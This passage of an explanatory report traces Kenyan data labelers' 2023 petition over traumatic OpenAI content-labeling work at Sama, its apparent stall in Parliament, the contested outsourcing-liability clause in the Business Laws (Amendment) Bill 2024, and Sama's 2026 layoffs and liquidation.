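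Lawyers for a former TikTok moderator have already made the worker's argument. Their letter, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ex-TikTok moderator alleges trauma and unfair dismissal*, alleges that failing to reduce the known risk of PTSD violated the existing Act. If they are right, the amendment would only have made the law clearer, which would still have been useful because inspectors are more likely to look for a hazard that the law names. Musa Nyandusi, the labor ministry's secretary for occupational safety, told Wangari in 2024 that the government had recognized loopholes in its safety policy.

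The amendment would have done little about penalties. An employer who breaches the general duty faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to Sh500,000 (then about $3,500), which is small compared with contracts worth $200,000.

### How OpenAI and Sama replied

OpenAI replied within about a week. In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, a spokesperson called the labeling "challenging work" and the workers' efforts "immensely valuable". They said such work had to be done "humanely and willingly", so OpenAI set its own ethical and wellness standards and shared them. The company did not respond to the specific claims about missing support and mental illness or offer a remedy.

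In its reply, OpenAI concedes that the work was hard on people and that it has some responsibility for how contractors do it. OpenAI doesn't say whether Sama received the standards in 2021 or whether anyone at OpenAI checked that Sama followed them. If the petitioners are right about their contracts, the project failed OpenAI's own test that the work be done "willingly," because people can't willingly accept work that nobody has described to them.

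OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known how small a share of its hourly fee reached the workers. It told TheWrap that it had first hired Sama partly for its "commitment to good practices". It also said that when it later asked about working conditions, Sama replied that it was leaving content moderation. If this is accurate, Sama never properly answered OpenAI's question.

Sama's replies were more defensive. In August 2023, it denied to the Guardian that its psychological support had been inadequate, according to Privacy International. The petitioners' own accounts indicate that Sama provided some counselling, but they contradict the company about the quality. Sama also told The Wall Street Journal that it had provided prayer and meditation rooms, and that its leadership had been unaware of the project's psychological impact.

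Sama must have known that the material could do harm. The company paid a monthly bonus because the material was explicit, and one labeler told Perrigo that when the work ended, staff heard that Sama did not want to expose them to such content again. But its executives may not have known that particular people were ill, especially if team leaders or counsellors did not report it to them.

In May 2024, a Sama spokesperson told Wangari that Sama had left content moderation in March 2023, no longer worked with OpenAI and "did not complete its pilot project" for the company. The statement did not address the allegations about how Sama treated its labelers in 2021 and 2022. The word "pilot" is confusing because Sama had earlier used it for the image project, not the text labeling. OpenAI did not answer Wangari's questions.

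Most of what remains in dispute is about facts that the companies, their staff or doctors could establish:

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the contracts describe the work? | The signed contracts and any written notice of the change from images to text |
| How much counselling did labelers get? | Appointment logs, counsellors' licences and sworn testimony from the managers accused of refusing individual sessions |
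| What did Sama's leaders know? | Counsellors' reports, internal messages and testimony from team leaders and executives |
| What did OpenAI require, and did it check? | The three contracts, the wellness standards and the companies' correspondence |
| Did the work cause lasting illness? | Medical examinations, read alongside earlier health records |
| Who lost their jobs, and what did Sama owe them? | Payroll records and any redundancy notices sent to the labor office |

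Some of this evidence may soon be lost. An employer must keep the written details of a worker's contract for five years after the job ends, according to Kenya Law. For the three petitioners who left Sama at the end of 2022, that period lasts until the end of 2027, and Sama has been selling off its assets since 2026. If an employer can't produce a contract, it must prove or disprove any disputed term. That rule would help a labeler who sued, but it applies only in legal proceedings, and the petitioners had gone to Parliament.

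## What Parliament did, 2023 to 2026

The petition appears never to have reached the floor of the National Assembly. In June 2026, nearly three years after the four labelers filed it, the Assembly's list of petitions presented to the House did not include it. Other petitions about technology got hearings and reports in that time. The Senate also passed a bill that critics say would stop outsourced workers from suing the foreign companies whose work they do.

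### How a petition moves through the House

Anyone in Kenya can petition Parliament, including to ask for a new law or a change to an existing one. Under the Petition to Parliament (Procedure) Act of 2012, petitioners submit the petition to the clerk of the House or have a member present it. They must state, among other things, what they have already done to try to resolve the matter and whether it is before a court. The clerk has seven days to check the petition. If something is missing, the clerk can tell the petitioners how to fix it; otherwise, the clerk forwards the petition to the Speaker.

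The Speaker or another member then presents the petition at a sitting of the House. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) shows the later steps. The petition goes to the Public Petitions Committee unless the House refers it to a specialist committee, such as health or transport. The committee has about three months to investigate and report back, and can ask for more time. Once the committee has tabled its report and sent it to the petitioners, the petition counts as "Concluded", whether or not anyone has acted on the request.

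The House can also debate the report and vote to adopt it. Adoption endorses the committee's recommendations but doesn't change any law by itself. Of the 114 petitions on the list, 92 had been concluded by June 2026, and the House had adopted reports on only eight.

### The missing petition

The tracker, dated 11 June 2026, lists 114 petitions presented since November 2022. None comes from the four petitioners or concerns Sama, OpenAI or content moderation. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2025* (2025) does not list the petition in its entries for July to November 2023 either, so clerks did not drop it from the latest edition.

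The simplest explanation is that nobody presented the petition. In that case, no committee had a duty to investigate, and the three-month deadline never took effect.

It is harder to tell where the petition stopped. Clerks number petitions each year, roughly in order of arrival. No. 36 of 2023 reached the House on 29 June and No. 41 on 15 August, so a petition filed on 11 July could well have had a number in between. The tracker skips 37, 38, 39 and 42, and the clerk's office may have registered the labelers' petition under one of these numbers before it stalled. But the gaps are weak evidence, because the tracker omits 29 of the numbers from 1 to 82 for that year without explanation. Petitioners may have withdrawn some of the missing petitions, and the clerk may have found others defective.

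Members could also have dealt with the labelers' complaints in ways the tracker leaves out, such as through petitions to the Senate, questions to ministers or informal meetings. The clerk's correspondence with the petitioners would show whether anyone replied to them. But the headline of Wangari's May 2024 article, *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, suggests that no inquiry had begun ten months after the filing.

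Once a petition was presented, a committee report usually followed. The House received 54 petitions in 2023, and by June 2026 committees had reported on 51. A member had withdrawn one, and two were still under consideration. If the labelers' petition had been among the 54, a committee would very probably have reported on it, though perhaps late.

The petition's subject was not an obvious obstacle. The Public Petitions Committee reported on the dismissal of workers at Bohemian Flowers, a company in Nakuru County, and of a single employee at ABSA Bank. It also took up a request from the Robotics Society of Kenya for a Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill. The committee was therefore willing to examine private employers and AI, though none of these petitions involved a foreign client that had hired a Kenyan contractor.

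### Petitions that advanced

Five weeks after the labelers filed their petition, the Speaker presented one from Bob Ndolo, the head of a consultancy, asking Kenya to ban TikTok. A year later, the Speaker presented a petition from the Digital Boda Riders and Deliveries Association of Kenya, which sought legal recognition and protection for motorcycle riders who get their work through apps. These dates and those for the flower workers come from the National Assembly of Kenya.

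| | TikTok ban | App-based riders | Bohemian Flowers workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Public Petitions | Transport and Infrastructure | Public Petitions |
| Presented | 15 August 2023 | 18 September 2024 | 5 December 2023 |
| Report due | 15 November 2023 | 11 February 2025 | 5 March 2024 |
| Report tabled | 25 September 2024 | 20 February 2025 | 23 April 2025 |
| House adopted report | 18 February 2026 | 2 April 2025 | No adoption listed |

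The TikTok petition is the closest Parliament came to examining the labelers' line of work. During its hearings, while the labelers' petition was making no progress, the committee questioned Majorel, the outsourcing company that had taken over Facebook moderation from Sama. But Ndolo's complaint was about what TikTok shows its users, whereas the labelers wanted an inquiry into how their kind of work affects the people who do it.

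Parliament was slow to deal with even a prominent petition, the one on TikTok. The report on it came ten months late, and the House took almost 17 more months to vote on the report. A member gave notice in April 2025 of a motion to adopt it, but the House did not debate it until February 2026, after a new notice in the next parliamentary session.

The riders' petition took six and a half months from presentation to adoption, while the TikTok petition took two and a half years. The riders' petition is also the better comparison with the labelers' petition, because it came from people who worked for technology companies and had little legal protection. The choice of committee may explain part of the difference in time. By June 2026, specialist committees had finished with five petitions on the list, each in about six months or less, while the Public Petitions Committee often took more than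 a year. A petition to amend the Employment Act could have gone to the committee on labor, if someone had presented it. The size of each group may also have mattered, since members of Parliament represent far more motorcycle riders than data labelers.

By April 2025, the riders, unlike the labelers, had a committee's findings and the House's endorsement of them. They still needed new legislation or regulations to secure the protection they had requested.

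### The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024

Parliament did take up the law on outsourced technology work, but at the request of industry. The government printer published *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Senate Bill No. 51) on 11 November 2024. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, sponsored the bill. Most of the argument has been about a clause on business process outsourcing.

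SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, quotes the clause in *Kenya: the human cost of Big Tech's power*. The clause would make an outsourcing company responsible for "any claim raised by an employee" about the employment contract. The company could not argue in its defense that someone else had benefited from the employee's work.

TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents the proposed law as a way to regulate contractors amid growing scrutiny of working conditions. SOMO interprets it as protecting the contractors' clients, and concludes that workers could still sue Sama but not Meta.

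The quoted words fit TechCabal's description more directly, because they make the contractor liable and don't mention the client. But SOMO's concern is reasonable, because a client could argue that Parliament had decided who is responsible for outsourced workers, and that a court should no longer look past the contractor to the client, as Justice Ongaya had provisionally done in the moderators' case. The contractor might then be the only company that a future labeler on a project like OpenAI's could sue.

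If so, the clause would do little for Sama itself. It would make Sama answerable for its employees' claims and take away one of its defenses. This is nearly the reverse of what President William Ruto told the company at a town hall on 9 December 2024. He said that people had taken Sama to court and caused it "real trouble", but that because the law had changed, "nobody will take you to court again on any matter".

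Ruto was also wrong about the timing, because the Senate had not yet given the bill its first reading. He may have been thinking of a different bill with the same name, *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (National Assembly of Kenya, 2024), which became law two days later. Nation reports more cautiously that he said he was preparing to sign a bill to prevent such lawsuits.

#### The case for jobs

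Cheruiyot said that the Ministry of Trade and Industry had collected the proposals from businesses as part of a program to make Kenya more competitive. He called them "laws which the industry is asking us to review", Kenyans.co.ke reported. He said that outsourcing employed thousands of people and had "the potential to explode and employ millions". Ruto said that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda.

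This argument is a serious one for a government that has promised work to young people. An observer told TIME that Ruto was in effect presenting lawsuits like the one against Meta as a threat to young Kenyans' future. But Cheruiyot's figure of "millions" is hard to believe, because Sama was one of the best-known employers in the industry and Fairwork counted little more than 3,000 workers there in 2025.

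Companies sometimes exaggerate the threat to leave. SOMO describes how Uber and its rival Bolt fought a plan to cap their commission on rides at 15 percent, warning that the limit would eliminate "tens of thousands of economic opportunities". The government set the cap at 18 percent in 2022. Uber challenged the rules in court, then dropped the case and took out a licence.

Data work is easier to move than Uber's ride-hailing, however, because a client can send text or video to workers almost anywhere. SOMO cites a media investigation that found Meta's moderation work had gone to Ghana. The government's fear of losing jobs was therefore well founded, even if the bill was a poor answer to it. Limiting workers' claims to keep such work also makes the jobs less worth having, and another country can still offer the client a better deal.

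#### Who asked for the clause

Tech workers who later challenged the bill claim that Meta and Sama lobbied for it after the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face trial in Kenya. Meta has denied advocating for the bill, according to SOMO.

The idea is older than that ruling. SOMO quotes Ruto thanking Meta for considering Kenya for outsourced work and promising that "we are reworking the legislation". He was speaking at an Independence Day celebration with Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of public policy, in attendance. SOMO dates the event to March 2024, although Kenya celebrates its independence in December. Either date is well before the court's decision, so the lost appeal can't have been the original reason, though it may have added urgency.

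The evidence about Sama is stronger, because the president said he acted because of the company's legal trouble. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) also reports that Sama took the problem to him. The investigation identified at least 12 publicly documented dealings between Kenya and global technology companies since 2023, and found that the agreements and negotiations behind many of them remained largely hidden.

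Mercy Mutemi, who announced the labelers' petition in 2023 and now directs The Oversight Lab, told SOMO that the bill was an example of "legislative capture". In her view, it began with a court case, then went to the president, and only then reached Parliament. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, similarly argues that a government eager for outsourcing jobs has effectively taken Meta's side. Cheruiyot said openly that the industry had asked for the changes, so this argument does not depend on a secret request from Meta. The labelers had no comparable route to the Senate's majority leader.

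#### The workers' challenge and the bill's status

The Kenya Union of Gig Workers publicly opposed the bill within weeks (Kihaki, 2024, *Outrage over proposed law to gag tech workers*). Gig workers later called on the government to amend three clauses in the bill, which they said favored foreign investors over local workers (Kipruto, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). The Senate still gave the bill its second reading on 29 May 2025 and its third on 7 August.

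A month later, 35 tech workers, including content moderators and people who worked for ride-hailing apps, challenged the bill in the High Court with The Oversight Lab's support. Kenya's constitution requires Parliament to involve the public in making laws, and the workers argued that the Senate had held no sessions where they could give their views. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in September 2025 that they sought an urgent order to stop the National Assembly from considering the bill.

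It is unclear whether the court granted that order. Even if the workers win, the clause could survive, because they are challenging how the Senate passed the bill. Senators could hold the missing sessions and then approve the same text.

The bill also still needed the National Assembly's approval and the president's signature, and the monitoring site Mzalendo shows no assent for it. According to the Senate of Kenya's *Bills Tracker* (2026), senators passed another bill to amend the Employment Act in August 2023, but the National Assembly rejected it in March 2024.

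### Layoffs, liquidation and new demands in 2026

Many of the jobs the bill was meant to protect disappeared while it was stalled. On 16 April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi and said it had tried and failed to persuade its client to keep the work there, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's Kenyan operations, called such changes standard in the industry and said the company's priority was to support its employees and maintain its other operations.

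The layoffs exposed a weakness in the government's plan for the sector. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that a few American technology companies supply much of Kenya's large-scale digital work. One client's decision can therefore end more than a thousand jobs at once. A law that protects clients from lawsuits does not stop them from leaving if they find a cheaper supplier or no longer need the work.

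*Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, by the labor campaign group Equidem, accuses Meta of cutting ties with Sama to evade accountability instead of correcting the harms workers had documented. The timing is suggestive, since Kenyan courts were still considering the moderators' cases against Meta. But ending the contract would not free Meta from claims about work already done, and Meta may have had other reasons to drop Sama.

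Perrigo reported on 9 November that Sama had written to creditors that it was winding down and liquidating its assets, and had cited lawsuits as a cause. The lawsuits were surely expensive, but Sama had operated under them for more than four years and had lost the Meta work only seven months earlier, so the lost contract was probably at least as important. Sama also had an interest in blaming people who were suing it. Supporters of the Senate bill could still take the liquidation as proof that litigation destroys jobs.

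The liquidation makes the bill's clause look riskier for workers, who could win a case against a bankrupt contractor and collect nothing. Former employees can petition Parliament about such a problem. In June 2026 the Speaker presented a petition from former staff of the supermarket chain Uchumi over unpaid salaries and final payments. The Public Petitions Committee was still considering it when the National Assembly published its list.

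In October 2026, a Senate committee rejected the AI Bill 2026, Kenya's first bill on artificial intelligence, because members feared that its harsh penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors would have to start again.

A month later, The Oversight Lab called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation in a statement titled "How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour". According to Ngugi, the group objected that workers currently have to pursue a contractor and cannot reach the company that benefits from their labor. Regulation that met this objection would need to make the client share responsibility, but the clause that the Senate passed in August 2025 places it on the contractor.
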